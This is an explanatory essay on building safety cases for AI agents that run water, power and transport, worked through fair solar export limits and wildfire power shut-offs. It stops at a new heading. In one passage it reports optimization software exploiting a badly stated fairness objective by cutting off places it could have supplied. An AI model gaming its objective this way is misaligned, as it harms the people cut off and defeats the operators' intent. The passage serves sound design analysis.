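# Safety Cases for AI Agents That Control Water, Power and Transport

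## Infrastructure-control agents and safety cases

Water companies, electricity networks and railways run their equipment with computers, most of which follow rules engineers wrote in advance. An infrastructure-control agent is software that instead uses machine learning or a language model to choose actions, such as how fast a pump runs, when a switch opens or how much power a household may send into the grid. It may act alone or need approval. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear and offshore oil operators have written safety cases for decades, but applying them to agents on public infrastructure is much newer. The need is growing. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* (2026) cites the US National Security Agency as saying that organisations are increasingly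 building AI into operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and move physical equipment.

### The control hierarchy

The basic unit of OT is the control loop, which the US standards institute NIST describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). In closed-loop control, a sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the value the operator wants, and works out a command. An actuator (a valve, breaker, switch or motor) carries out the command, and the next reading shows the effect. In open-loop control, the equipment follows fixed settings without feedback, and in manual mode, people control it entirely.

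Loops also nest, so the output of one loop becomes the set point of another, and cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. An AI agent can have a large effect without directly operating a valve, because changing one set point affects every loop beneath it.

Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and remote terminal units (RTUs) run the local control loops at the bottom of the hierarchy. A supervisory system oversees them. For equipment spread over a wide area, such as water mains, power lines or railway track, this is usually a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. Its control centre polls the field sites at intervals (every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples), shows operators the state of the network and sends out new set points. In NIST's rail example, the SCADA system also issues commands by itself, such as stopping a train before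 it enters a flooded section. A single site, such as a water treatment works or a power station, more often has a distributed control system (DCS), which supervises the local controllers in much the same way.

Some plants add a safety instrumented system, which forces the process into a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. Engineers often keep it independent of the ordinary control system so that one failure cannot disable both. According to NIST, these systems are typically used in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, so an agent controlling a water main or a village power line may not have one as a backup.

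Engineers commonly sort all this equipment into the levels of the Purdue model. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries also used the model to sort AI, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| Purdue level | What is there | Example uses of AI |
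|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models and for spotting large deviations |
| 1: Local controllers | PLCs and RTUs | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a known safe state |
| 2: Local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment faults and alert operators |
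| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Databases of past readings, production management systems | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Business IT | Agents and language models for workflow; analysis of OT and IT data for threats |

On this account, predictive machine learning typically belongs at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Every example at levels 2 and 3 ends in an alert or a recommendation to a person. The table has no entry for an agent that does supervisory work by sending set points to many sites without a person in between.

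### The feeder example

One agent of this sort will serve as the running example. A feeder is a local electricity line that carries power from a substation to a street or a village. Voltage normally falls a little along the way. When rooftop solar panels produce more than the houses use, the surplus flows back towards the substation and the voltage rises along the line instead. The simplified model that de Carvalho, Capitanescu and colleagues (2026), in *Allocation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Radial Distribution Networks*, set beside the full equations makes the effect easy to see. For one stretch of line,

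$$V_{\text{far}}^2 = V_{\text{near}}^2 - 2(rP + xQ)$$

where $P$ is the real power flowing away from the substation, $Q$ is the reactive power (the part that swings back and forth without doing work), and $r$ and $x$ are the resistance and reactance of the stretch. Export makes $P$ negative. Once it is negative enough to outweigh the reactive term, the far end has the higher voltage.

In the example, the voltage at every house must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit (pu). That is 95% to 105% of the nominal voltage, or 218.5 to 241.5 volts on a 230-volt line. The band is illustrative, and De Carvalho and colleagues allowed 0.90 to 1.10 pu in their simulations.

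The older remedy is one fixed export cap for everybody. *Risk Assessment of Fair Multi-Period Dynamic Operating Envelopes under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the newer one, limits that vary with time and the state of the network, which power engineers call dynamic operating envelopes. "Export limits" is the clearer name here, because in a safety case "operating envelope" means the range of conditions and actions within which the case claims that the agent is safe.

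About every 15 minutes, the agent uses the substation voltage and a forecast of household demand to compute a limit for each solar owner. It sends the limit to the owner's inverter, the device that converts the panels' output into mains current, and the inverter handles local control within that limit.

### Kinds of agent

Three quite different programs could do this job, and they call for different evidence.

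The first is fixed-rule automation, which is a baseline rather than an agent in the sense above. De Carvalho and colleagues wrote such a program for allocating limits. It finds the customer who could use the most capacity if everyone else used none, and grants that customer the smallest of three amounts: the customer's maximum, the transformer's spare capacity, or the remaining voltage room. It then updates what is left and moves to the next customer. An engineer can read the procedure line by line and work out by hand what it will do.

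A learned controller has no such procedure to read. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over many trials, it adjusts its internal parameters so that its actions bring more reward in the long run. For the feeder, the reward might be the energy exported minus a penalty whenever a voltage leaves the band. The trained controller uses a large set of these parameters to turn readings into limits, so the operator has to infer its behaviour from tests, mathematical bounds or a separate check on its output.

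The third kind is a language model that calls engineering tools. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop in which the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, issues a command or runs a tool, and updates its memory. On the feeder, it might read a voltage alarm, run a power-flow program on a proposed set of limits, revise the limits and send them out. Unlike traditional automation, the agent can compose a new sequence of actions, but this freedom also lets errors accumulate from one turn of the loop to the next, and some actions are irreversible. CISA adds that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same inputs may produce different outputs, and passing a test once proves little.

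In a mixed design, a language-model agent can leave all the arithmetic to a well-tested solver, which removes one source of error. But the agent can still give the solver an outdated map of the network or the wrong objective, and the result can then be wrong even if the solver works correctly.

### Degrees of authority

The kind of software does not settle how much it may do. A language model that only drafts advice can be less dangerous than a small learned controller with direct access to a pump. CISA separates passive systems, whose recommendations go through a normal change process, from active ones that directly influence control. A finer scale, with four degrees, is more useful for a safety case:

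- Advising: the agent proposes export limits, and an engineer decides whether to enter them.
- Acting after approval: the agent prepares the commands and sends them once an engineer agrees.
- Acting unless vetoed: the agent announces the commands, waits for a set time, and sends them if nobody objects.
- Acting alone: the agent sends the commands at once, and people see the record afterwards.

The largest step is probably from approval to veto, because an agent that waits for a veto goes ahead if the engineer on duty is busy elsewhere, while an agent that needs approval does nothing.

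Human approval stops working as a safeguard when there are too many decisions to review. A feeder that gets new limits every 15 minutes needs 96 approvals a day. A company with a thousand feeders would need 96,000, or more than one every second, which is too fast for anyone to review them. An operator who claims human approval as a safeguard therefore has to show that the person approving has enough time and information to refuse.

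### Reliable and still misaligned

Public values here are the aims and limits that a law, licence, standard or public decision sets for a service, such as safety, continuity, affordability and fair treatment. Value alignment is how closely the agent's behaviour matches those values, including in conditions its designers did not foresee.

Reliability is a narrower property, which Al-Refai and colleagues define as consistent behaviour within the intended operating conditions, with a failure rate that the deployment can tolerate. They consider separately whether an agent's actions stay within physical, legal and procedural limits. An agent can do well on both and still produce results that the public did not ask for.

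On the feeder, an obvious task for the agent is to maximise total export while keeping every voltage within the permitted band. De Carvalho and colleagues solved this problem on a small test line with two customers, one near the substation and one further out, and a transformer big enough that only voltage mattered. All three of their methods allocated all the export to the near customer (67.1 kW in the simplified model, 70.9 kW in the full one) and none to the far customer. Nothing malfunctioned, and the highest voltage was 1.100 pu, exactly the permitted maximum. Power from the far customer passes through both stretches of cable, so each kilowatt raises the voltage at the far end twice as much as a kilowatt from the near customer. A program that maximises only the total therefore allocates the export to the near customer.

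With the tighter ceiling of 1.05 pu, the same simplified equations show that the near customer alone could export 38.7 kW. If the two customers had equal limits, each could export just under 15 kW, or 29.7 kW together. Equal limits would therefore reduce the total export by about a quarter. Whether equal treatment justifies that reduction is a public decision that cannot be derived from the physics.

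The problem is, to a fair extent, a badly written objective that a fairness rule can fix. *Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* (2026) starts from the "technical" limits, which maximise the total, and then sets "fair" limits at or below them, whose sum may not exceed a chosen fraction of the technical total. But a fix made for one condition can fail in another. De Carvalho and colleagues also ran their test line with a small transformer, so that transformer capacity ran out before voltage reached its limit. In the full model, the allocation then reversed to favour the far customer, who got 30.8 kW while the near customer got nothing, because the longer cable turns more of the power into heat and so reduces the load on the transformer. They warn that a rule weighted in favour of far customers could make unfairness worse on a line where this happens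 often.

In the simplified model, with the same small transformer, every split of 29.2 kW between the two customers was equally good. The researchers' choice of solver method determined which split the model produced. On a real line, a household's solar income could therefore depend on a software setting that few people outside the control room know about.

### Safety cases

A network company that wants to run such an agent has to convince people outside the company that it is safe, and the established way to do that is a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) quote a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The operating environment is an important part of this definition, because a case for one feeder doesn't show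 that the agent is safe on the next one if that line has longer cables or twice as many panels.

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, where Feakins and colleagues date their formal introduction to 1965. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) explains that under the Nuclear Installations Act of that year, a plant needs a licence before it can operate, and one of the standard licence conditions requires an adequate safety case. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after fires and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 men on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, reproduced in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each installation. Britain's safety regulator, HSE (1995), counts the offshore safety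 case regulations of 1992 among the inquiry's results. They took effect on 31 May 1993, and operators delivered all but one of 215 cases on time, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*.

The regime rests on a principle from an earlier British review of workplace safety that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it. So the operator writes the case, and a competent, independent regulator challenges it and may forbid the activity. The operator must show that it has identified and assessed all the relevant risks and reduced them as low as is reasonably practicable, a standard that takes cost into account and justifies greater expense for greater risks. Once the regulator accepts the case, it is an offence to run the plant in any way other than the case describes.

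Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, thought that most of the benefit of a safety case came from preparing it. While writing its case, one operator discovered that long runs of pressure-relief pipe had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. Wilkinson also reported that some well-run installations submitted poor cases, and that some poor installations submitted cases that made conditions look better than they were. Because the latter is a constant risk with safety cases, regulators inspect the plant as well as the document.

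Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of recent safety cases for advanced AI models. Many of those cases argue that a model is safe to release because tests at the end of development found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues respond that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step. They want a safety case to start with the design and continue until the system is retired.

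For the feeder, the main claim might be that, with the present number of solar owners and forecasts no more than 15 minutes old, the agent keeps every house on the line between 0.95 and 1.05 pu and gives no owner less than the regulator's minimum share. The voltage part is close to what nuclear and offshore operators have always had to show. The part about shares fits the method less well, since safety cases were developed for major accidents and an unfair export limit injures nobody. It also lacks an obvious counterpart to "as low as is reasonably practicable", because an operator can usually reduce a risk further by spending more, but on a full line can increase one owner's share only by reducing another's.

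## Turning public values into objectives and limits

Somebody has to define "fair" for a line before a learned controller can run it fairly. For part of that definition, the operator can copy a number from a published standard. The standards leave other choices open, and if nobody makes them, the controller will use the software's default settings.

### Where the values are written down

Statutes usually set broad duties, such as keeping a supply safe and continuous. Licences set conditions for a named company, and technical standards supply most of the numbers. Drinking-water standards, for example, list the highest permitted concentration of each contaminant. For electricity, *Voltage Sensitivity-Based Fair Allocation of Operating Envelopes in Distribution Networks* (Zabihi, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) takes its 2% limit on voltage unbalance from an international standard. Voltage unbalance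 measures how far the three phases of a supply differ from one another.

Even a precise standard can leave much undecided. The 2010 edition of EN 50160, the European standard for the voltage that customers receive, requires the ten-minute average to stay within 10% of nominal for 95% of each week. In the remaining 5%, which is 8.4 hours, the voltage may fall as low as 85% of nominal. The standard does not specify when those hours occur, so a controller could comply while giving the same street low voltage for over an hour every evening.

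Reliability targets often have a similar gap, because they average over customers. A company with 1,000 customers and a target of 60 minutes without power per customer per year can meet it by disconnecting everyone for an hour or by disconnecting the same ten households for 100 hours each.

Rules for priority customers fill part of this gap. Network companies in Great Britain must keep a register of people who need extra help in a power cut, including those who depend on medical equipment at home. But the register doesn't specify how many other households a company may disconnect to keep one of these people supplied.

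Fairness is the least clearly defined of these values. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (De Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators require network companies to provide a "level-playing field" for all consumers, but the studies it reviews share no common definition of fairness. The broader purpose of export limits is also unsettled. *Peer-to-Peer Energy Markets With Uniform Pricing* (2025) lists maximising social welfare, minimising losses and maximising grid capacity as objectives an operator might adopt, and these can produce different limits on the same line.

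### Limits, quantities and sharing rules

Software can represent a public value as a hard limit, a quantity to maximise or a sharing rule. Every action must satisfy a hard limit, such as a voltage ceiling, and no benefit elsewhere makes up for a breach. For a quantity to maximise, such as exported energy, more is always better. A sharing rule governs how a total is divided among people, so the software also needs a record of who received what.

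*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) draws a distinction similar to the one between a limit and a quantity. It separates "right" and "wrong", which do not come in degrees, from "good" and "bad", which do. Under a hard voltage ceiling of 1.05 pu, operating at 1.051 pu is wrong. If the ceiling is replaced by a penalty that grows with voltage, 1.051 pu becomes slightly bad, and an agent can accept it in return for exporting enough extra power.

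If the designer writes a safety value as a penalty, the agent can trade it away, but making every value a hard limit may leave no action that satisfies them all. Voltage should normally be a hard limit, which a separate check can enforce while the agent runs, and total export should normally be an objective. Each owner's share of the export can be either, since a regulator might guarantee each owner a minimum and leave the rest to a sharing rule.

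### The constrained decision problem

The standard way to combine a quantity with limits, for an agent that acts repeatedly, is the constrained Markov decision process. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) defines it with one cost. With several costs and discounting, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_i(\pi)\le d_i\ \text{ for every cost } i,$$

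where the expected discounted reward and costs are

$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big],\qquad C_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[c_{i,0}+\gamma c_{i,1}+\gamma^2 c_{i,2}+\cdots\big].$$

The policy $\pi$ is the agent's method of choosing an action in each state of the network. The reward $r_t$ measures what the operator wants more of at step $t$, each $c_{i,t}$ measures something the operator wants to restrict, and $d_i$ is the limit on it. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random events, such as changes in cloud cover and household demand.

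On the feeder, the state includes the substation voltage and the demand forecast, and the action is a set of export limits. The reward is the energy exported in the next 15 minutes. One constraint could limit how far the highest voltage rises above 1.05 pu, and another could limit how far any owner falls short of a guaranteed minimum.

This approach suits a safety case because nobody has to decide how many kilowatt-hours a volt is equivalent to. The operator states a limit for each unwanted effect, and an outsider can compare that limit with the licence. But the limit applies to an average, which is a serious weakness.

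### How an average hides a large breach

A limit on average voltage excess can allow rare but large violations. For example, one controller might exceed a ceiling of 1.05 pu by 0.0001 pu in every 15-minute interval, which is about a fortieth of a volt on a 230-volt line. A second might stay within the band for 999 intervals and exceed the ceiling by 0.1 pu in the thousandth. Both average 0.0001 pu of excess, so both would meet a budget of that size. But about every ten days, the second controller would supply a house with 264.5 volts for 15 minutes.

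Discounting also distorts the objective. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per interval, a breach at this time tomorrow counts only 38% as much as one now.

Researchers have proposed two other kinds of limit. A chance limit restricts how often a cost may exceed some level. A tail limit restricts the average cost in the worst cases, a measure called conditional value at risk. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it as

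$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}[X]=\mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X\ge F_X^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right],$$

where $F_X^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ is the level that the cost $X$ exceeds with probability $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, this is the average over the worst 1% of cases. Applied interval by interval, the limits sort the two controllers differently:

| Limit on voltage excess | Steady controller | Erratic controller |
|---|---|---|
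| Average of at most 0.0001 pu | Complies | Complies |
| Any excess in at most 1% of intervals | Fails (100%) | Complies (0.1%) |
| Average of at most 0.001 pu in the worst 1% of intervals | Complies (0.0001 pu) | Fails (0.01 pu) |
| No excess in any interval | Fails | Fails |

Under the chance limit, the harmless controller fails and the dangerous one passes, because the limit ignores the size of a breach. EN 50160 reduces this problem by adding an outer bound of 85% to its 95% rule. For the feeder, a tail limit plus a hard outer ceiling is probably the better choice, though a tail limit is harder to verify because the worst 1% of a month's 2,880 intervals is only 29 observations.

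Evidence from a few selected conditions cannot support either kind of limit. *Risk Assessment of Fair Multi-Period Dynamic Operating Envelopes under Uncertainty* acknowledges this problem in an earlier method by the same researchers for setting fair export limits. They had confirmed that the export limits were feasible in six representative situations, but had not shown how often the network would exceed its own limits when forecasts were wrong.

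### Three owners on one line

Even with the voltage limit settled, the agent still needs a sharing rule. Suppose that three owners, near, middle and far from the substation, each want to export 50 kW. The substation is at 1.02 pu, so the ceiling of 1.05 pu leaves room for a rise of 0.03 pu. If the owners export $a$, $b$ and $c$ kilowatts, the limit is

$$0.0002a+0.0004b+0.0006c\le 0.03,$$

or, after dividing by 0.0002, $a+2b+3c\le150$. A kilowatt from the far owner uses three times as much of the voltage room as a kilowatt from the near one.

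The agent maximises the total by first filling the requests that use the fewest units per kW. The near owner's 50 kW uses 50 of the 150 units and the middle owner's 50 kW uses the other 100, so the far owner gets nothing.

Proportional fairness maximises the product $abc$ instead. No change from the resulting allocation can give some owners percentage gains that add up to more than the others' percentage losses. Here, that allocation gives each owner 0.01 pu of voltage room, which allows exports of 50, 25 and 16.7 kW. Equal shares give each owner the same power, which is 25 kW because $6\times25=150$.

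| Rule | Near (kW) | Middle (kW) | Far (kW) | Total (kW) | Loss of total | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum total | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0.67 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 | 25 | 16.7 | 91.7 | 8.3% | 0.82 |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 25% | 1 |

In their review, de Carvalho and colleagues call the "loss of total" the price of fairness, $(U-F)/U$, where $U$ is the largest possible total and $F$ is the total under the fair rule. Jain's index is the square of the total divided by the product of the number of owners and the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 when all shares are the same.

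All three allocations raise the voltage by exactly 0.03 pu, so there is no engineering reason to prefer one, and an argument based only on voltage would approve any of them. Each rule can be reasonably defended. Maximising the total puts the most solar energy on the grid. Proportional fairness divides the scarce resource, which is the permitted voltage rise. Equal shares give the same return to people who bought the same panels and had no say in where the substation was built.

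A guaranteed minimum narrows the choice. A guarantee of 15 kW rules out the first allocation and leaves the other two. A guarantee of 30 kW is impossible because it would need a rise of 0.036 pu. If a regulator promised it, no agent could obey the rules.

### Weights, priorities and menus

Designers often want to balance the total against fairness instead of choosing one extreme. The simplest method is a weighted sum. Suppose the agent maximises the total plus $\lambda$ times the smallest share, where $\lambda$ is a weight the designer picks:

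- Below $\lambda=0.5$, the answer is still 50, 50 and 0 kW.
- Between 0.5 and 3, it is 50, 20 and 20 kW.
- Above 3, it is 25 kW each.

Raising the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 takes 30 kW from the middle owner, while raising it from 0.51 to 2.99 changes nothing. Apart from a tie at exactly 0.5, no weight produces the proportional allocation. The weight appears to express how much fairness matters, but its effect depends on the cables, so few members of the public could tell what they were agreeing to. In *Analysis of Fairness-promoting Optimization Schemes of Photovoltaic Curtailments for Voltage Regulation*, Gupta and Molzahn (2024) likewise warn that the results of such schemes can be very sensitive to the weights.

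Lexicographic ordering avoids weights by ranking the objectives and using a lower one only to break ties in a higher one. With the total ranked first, the answer is 50, 50 and 0 kW. No other allocation reaches 100 kW, so there is no tie for the fairness objective to break. With the smallest share ranked first, the answer is 25 kW each, and the total has no effect. Strict priority suits safety, which the public does not want traded against other objectives, but it is too crude for balancing total export against fairness.

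An allowance softens this by limiting how much of the maximum total the operator may give up to raise the smallest share. With a limit of 10%, the answer is 50, 20 and 20 kW. *Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* uses a similar allowance, which caps how much more solar energy the fair allocation may waste than the technical one. But the paper's fair limits never exceed the technical ones, so the far owner in this example would stay at zero however large the allowance.

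The third approach postpones the choice. An option is Pareto efficient if no other option improves one objective without worsening another, and the Pareto set contains all such options. When the objectives are total export and the smallest share, the set runs from (100, 0) through (90, 20) to (75, 25), in kilowatts. This is the most useful form for a public decision because it shows how much of one objective must be given up to improve the other. Raising the worst-off owner's share from 0 to 20 kW reduces total export by 10 kW, and raising it by another 5 kW reduces total export by a further 15 kW.

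These methods also apply to learning agents. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate reward for each objective instead of a single number. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues, who argued that separate rewards may produce aligned behaviour that is difficult or impossible to obtain from a single number.

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramià Amorós and colleagues, 2022) proposes a two-step method. The designer first expresses the moral value as a reward separate from the agent's own objective. An algorithm then merges the two into a single reward, so that an agent pursuing its own objective also learns to behave ethically. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto,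 Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several moral values at once.

The merging step has to find a weight that makes the weighted sum agree with strict priority for the ethical objective. In the feeder example, if the ethical objective is the smallest share and the agent's own objective is total export, any weight above 3 does this. An ordinary learning algorithm could then optimize that sum. Calculating such a weight is better than guessing it.

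The 2022 guarantee holds only where value-aligned behaviour is possible, so it would not help with a promise of 30 kW each. The weight is also specific to one network. If the far owner's coefficient were 0.0008 instead of 0.0006, the threshold would rise from 3 to 4, and a weight of 3.5 would give 50, 16.7 and 16.7 kW instead of equal shares. An operator who copies a reward function from one feeder to another therefore has to redo the calculation.

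### The cost of fair curtailment

Curtailment is the solar output that owners could have produced but had to give up. In Gupta and Molzahn's simulations on a standard low-voltage test network, with strong sun and low demand, sharing curtailment more fairly increased the total only slightly. Their scheme tracks past curtailment so that owners who have already lost a lot of output are less likely to lose more. Over one day, it raised curtailment from 29.4% to 32.0% of the available solar output and Jain's index of fairness from 0.81 to 0.91. Over seven days, it raised curtailment from 24.2% to 25.8% and the index from 0.87 to 0.93. The burden was shared more evenly over a week than over a single day, so a sharing rule needs to specify the accounting period.

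Zabihi and colleagues found much larger losses from fairness when they compared two rules on two test feeders, one with 9 solar units and one with 27. Their proportional rule fixes each owner's share in advance according to how strongly that owner's power affects the voltage. Their max-min rule raises the worst-off owners' shares as far as the network allows. For the three owners above, the proportional rule would give 50, 25 and 16.7 kW, and the max-min rule would give 25 kW each.

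They measured the price as the loss in the total range of real and reactive power open to the owners:

| Test feeder | Unbalance limit | Proportional | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 solar units | No | 16.2% | 6.8% |
| 9 solar units | Yes | 27.1% | 24.9% |
| 27 solar units | No | 43.6% | 35.6% |
| 27 solar units | Yes | 51.5% | 54.2% |

Fairness causes a smaller loss under the max-min rule than under the proportional rule in three of the four rows, the reverse of the three-owner example. The proportional rule fixes the ratios beforehand, so it can stop while some owners still have unused room. Adding the unbalance limit increased every loss, because both rules move all the owners on a phase together and the most sensitive owner then limits the rest. An engineering limit unrelated to fairness can therefore increase the loss that fairness causes.

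The fairness rules also differ in computing time. On the larger feeder, without the unbalance limit, the max-min rule took 1,274 seconds on a laptop and the proportional rule took 218. An agent that sends new limits every 15 minutes has only 900 seconds. The laptop times overstate what the agent would need, because Zabihi and colleagues solved for 72 combinations of real and reactive power and an export limit needs only one. Still, an operator may prefer one definition of fairness because it runs faster, and if so, the safety case should disclose this.

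Someone must still choose a fairness rule when the controller is learned. In *Fair Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for PV Active Control in LV Distribution Networks* (2024), the agents solved the voltage problems in every control scenario, whether or not their objective included fairness. *Model-Free Approach to Fair Solar PV Curtailment Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) set out three definitions of fairness for a learned curtailment controller and left which one suits a given situation for future work.

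How much solar power a fair scheme appears to lose also depends on what it replaces. According to *The Added Value of Coordinating Inverter Control* (2020), central coordination without a fairness objective raised some customers' curtailment by up to 20% compared with inverters acting on their own, while other customers lost nothing. But in *Reducing the Unfairness of Coordinated Inverter Dispatch in PV-Rich Distribution Networks* (Lusis, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020), a coordinated scheme with a fairness objective wasted less solar power than inverters that reacted only to local voltage. A company that moves from uncoordinated inverters to a fair agent may therefore lose no solar power overall.

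Different measures of fairness can rank the same schemes differently. Gupta and Molzahn used both Jain's index and the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality that is 0 when all shares are equal. When they compared schemes at similar levels of curtailment, the one with a record of past losses was fairer by Jain's index but less fair by the Gini coefficient. They could not fully explain the contradiction. An operator that reports only one index could choose the one that favours its agent without saying anything false.

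The unit used to compare owners also matters, because an owner whose export limit is half of a neighbour's may lose far less than half of the income. In *Assessing strategies to manage distributed photovoltaics in Swiss low-voltage networks* (2024), a 50% limit on feed-in reduced yearly solar production by less than 5%, presumably because panels seldom run near full power.

### Sharing wildfire shut-offs

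The stakes are higher when the burden is a power cut. Power lines can start wildfires, so utilities in dry regions sometimes switch them off in dangerous weather. Switching off different sets of lines can reduce fire risk by about the same amount but cut power to different communities.

*Sharing the Load* (Kody, West and Molzahn, 2022) simulated ten days of high fire risk in June 2021 on a test grid with 73 connection points and 120 lines, placed on a map of the south-western United States. For each day, the program first chose which lines to switch off without regard to fairness. It then solved the problem again with a fairness term, allowing fire risk to rise by at most 5% above its level in the first solution. This approach, priority with an allowance, limits how much safety can be given up for fairness.

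| Rule | Demand not supplied | Fire risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 13.7% | 92.8% |
| Heavier penalty for cutting off places that have already lost power | 14.7% | 92.5% |
| Smallest gap between the most and least affected places | 43.7% | 92.5% |

The penalty rule spread the outages much more evenly and added one percentage point of unmet demand, while the gap rule tripled the outages. Kody and colleagues suspect that the program cut off places it could have supplied, because this narrowed the gap as effectively as helping the worst-off. This is a small example of software exploiting a badly stated objective. The comparison somewhat favors the penalty rule, because its run put 75% of the weight on keeping total outages low and the gap rule's run put only 25%. The gap rule gave more reasonable results when the total had more weight.

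A rule that only minimizes the gap between owners on the feeder gives limits of 0, 0 and 0 kW the same score as limits of 25, 25 and 25 kW, because the gap is zero in both cases. A rule that raises the smallest share is safer because it ranks the second set higher.

The study also makes two value choices that are easy to overlook. The program discounts past outages by 10% a day, so one from a week ago counts for about half as much as one from yesterday. It also treats every connection point alike, whoever lives there. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) notes that shut-offs have affected medically vulnerable people and low-income households unequally. Losing the same number of kilowatt-hours does more harm to somebody on a home ventilator than to most other people. *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent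 Outage Uncertainty* (2025) weights shut-off decisions with an index of social vulnerability, though choosing the index is itself a value choice.

Any shutoff rule that gives serious weight to fire risk will place most of the outages on people in zones of high fire threat. *System and sub-system energy resilience during public safety power shutoffs* (2024) reports that only 7.6% of the circuits affected by shutoffs in California from 2018 to 2023 lay entirely outside those zones.

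### Who may choose the rule

The regulator has the strongest claim because it has a legal mandate, it can apply one rule to every company, and people who object can usually challenge its decision. In the review by de Carvalho and colleagues, the regulator's role is to settle on an acceptable "price of fairness", while the network company typically bears it through higher costs or less renewable energy. But only four of the 24 works in the review's table of interested parties represent the regulator. A regulator is also removed from local conditions, and a national formula can work badly on lines where the transformer, not the voltage, is the bottleneck.

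The utility knows its network and can correct a rule that works badly. But it bears much of the cost, so it has a reason to prefer a definition of fairness that is cheap to meet. It may also choose a definition without noticing, for example by accepting a solver's default setting.

The affected public has to live with the result, which is a good reason to consult it, but a simple vote could be unfair to a minority. If the three owners voted between the maximum total and equal shares, the near and middle owners would each gain 25 kW from the maximum total and would outvote the far owner, who would get nothing. A vote among owners would also exclude households without panels, which share the cost of the network through their bills.

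Some researchers propose that the software learn what people want. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) combine demonstrations of differing social norms into one Pareto-efficient policy, which people can then tune. *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) describes a traffic-signal agent for a simplified two-leg junction that adapts as drivers' preferences change, and reports better overall performance on speeds, stops and waits. Such methods could make consultation cheaper and more frequent, but someone must still decide whose preferences count. In the traffic example, the designers decided before training to use drivers' preferences.

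It seems most defensible to divide the work among the utility, its customers and the regulator. The utility computes the efficient options because it has the network model. Owners and other customers comment on the options in terms they can check, such as kilowatts per household. The regulator chooses an option and publishes its reasons. The safety case then cites that decision as it would cite a voltage standard. If the regulator has not decided, the operator should record its own rule as provisional and name the person who approved it.

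### Values that resist numbers

A deeper objection to the whole exercise is that some values lose their meaning when somebody puts a number on them. Few people would accept an exchange rate between one ventilator patient's electricity supply and the comfort of ten thousand households. Mathematical methods tend to rely on such comparisons always being possible. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, represents alignment with a value as an ordering of possible courses of action, from less to more aligned. This makes any two courses comparable, whereas the objection is that some cannot be compared.

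Hard limits and strict priorities answer part of the objection, because neither requires deciding how much of one value is worth giving up for another. An operator can forbid the agent to disconnect a registered patient without putting a number on the value of that patient's supply. But when a fire or a failed transformer makes it impossible to supply everyone on the register, somebody still has to choose, and an agent with no instruction for that case will choose arbitrarily. It is better for the agent to hand the decision to a person if there is time.

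Other values concern how a decision is made, and no reward for outcomes can capture those. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss whether an agent responds to a situation for the right reasons, as distinct from whether it picks the right action. They also point out that an agent trained on human feedback can offer no real justification beyond having maximised its reward. An owner whose limit has been zero all summer is entitled to a better explanation and a way to contest the limit. The operator must provide both, which requires keeping a record of the rule, forecast and network data behind each limit.

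## How the safety argument is built

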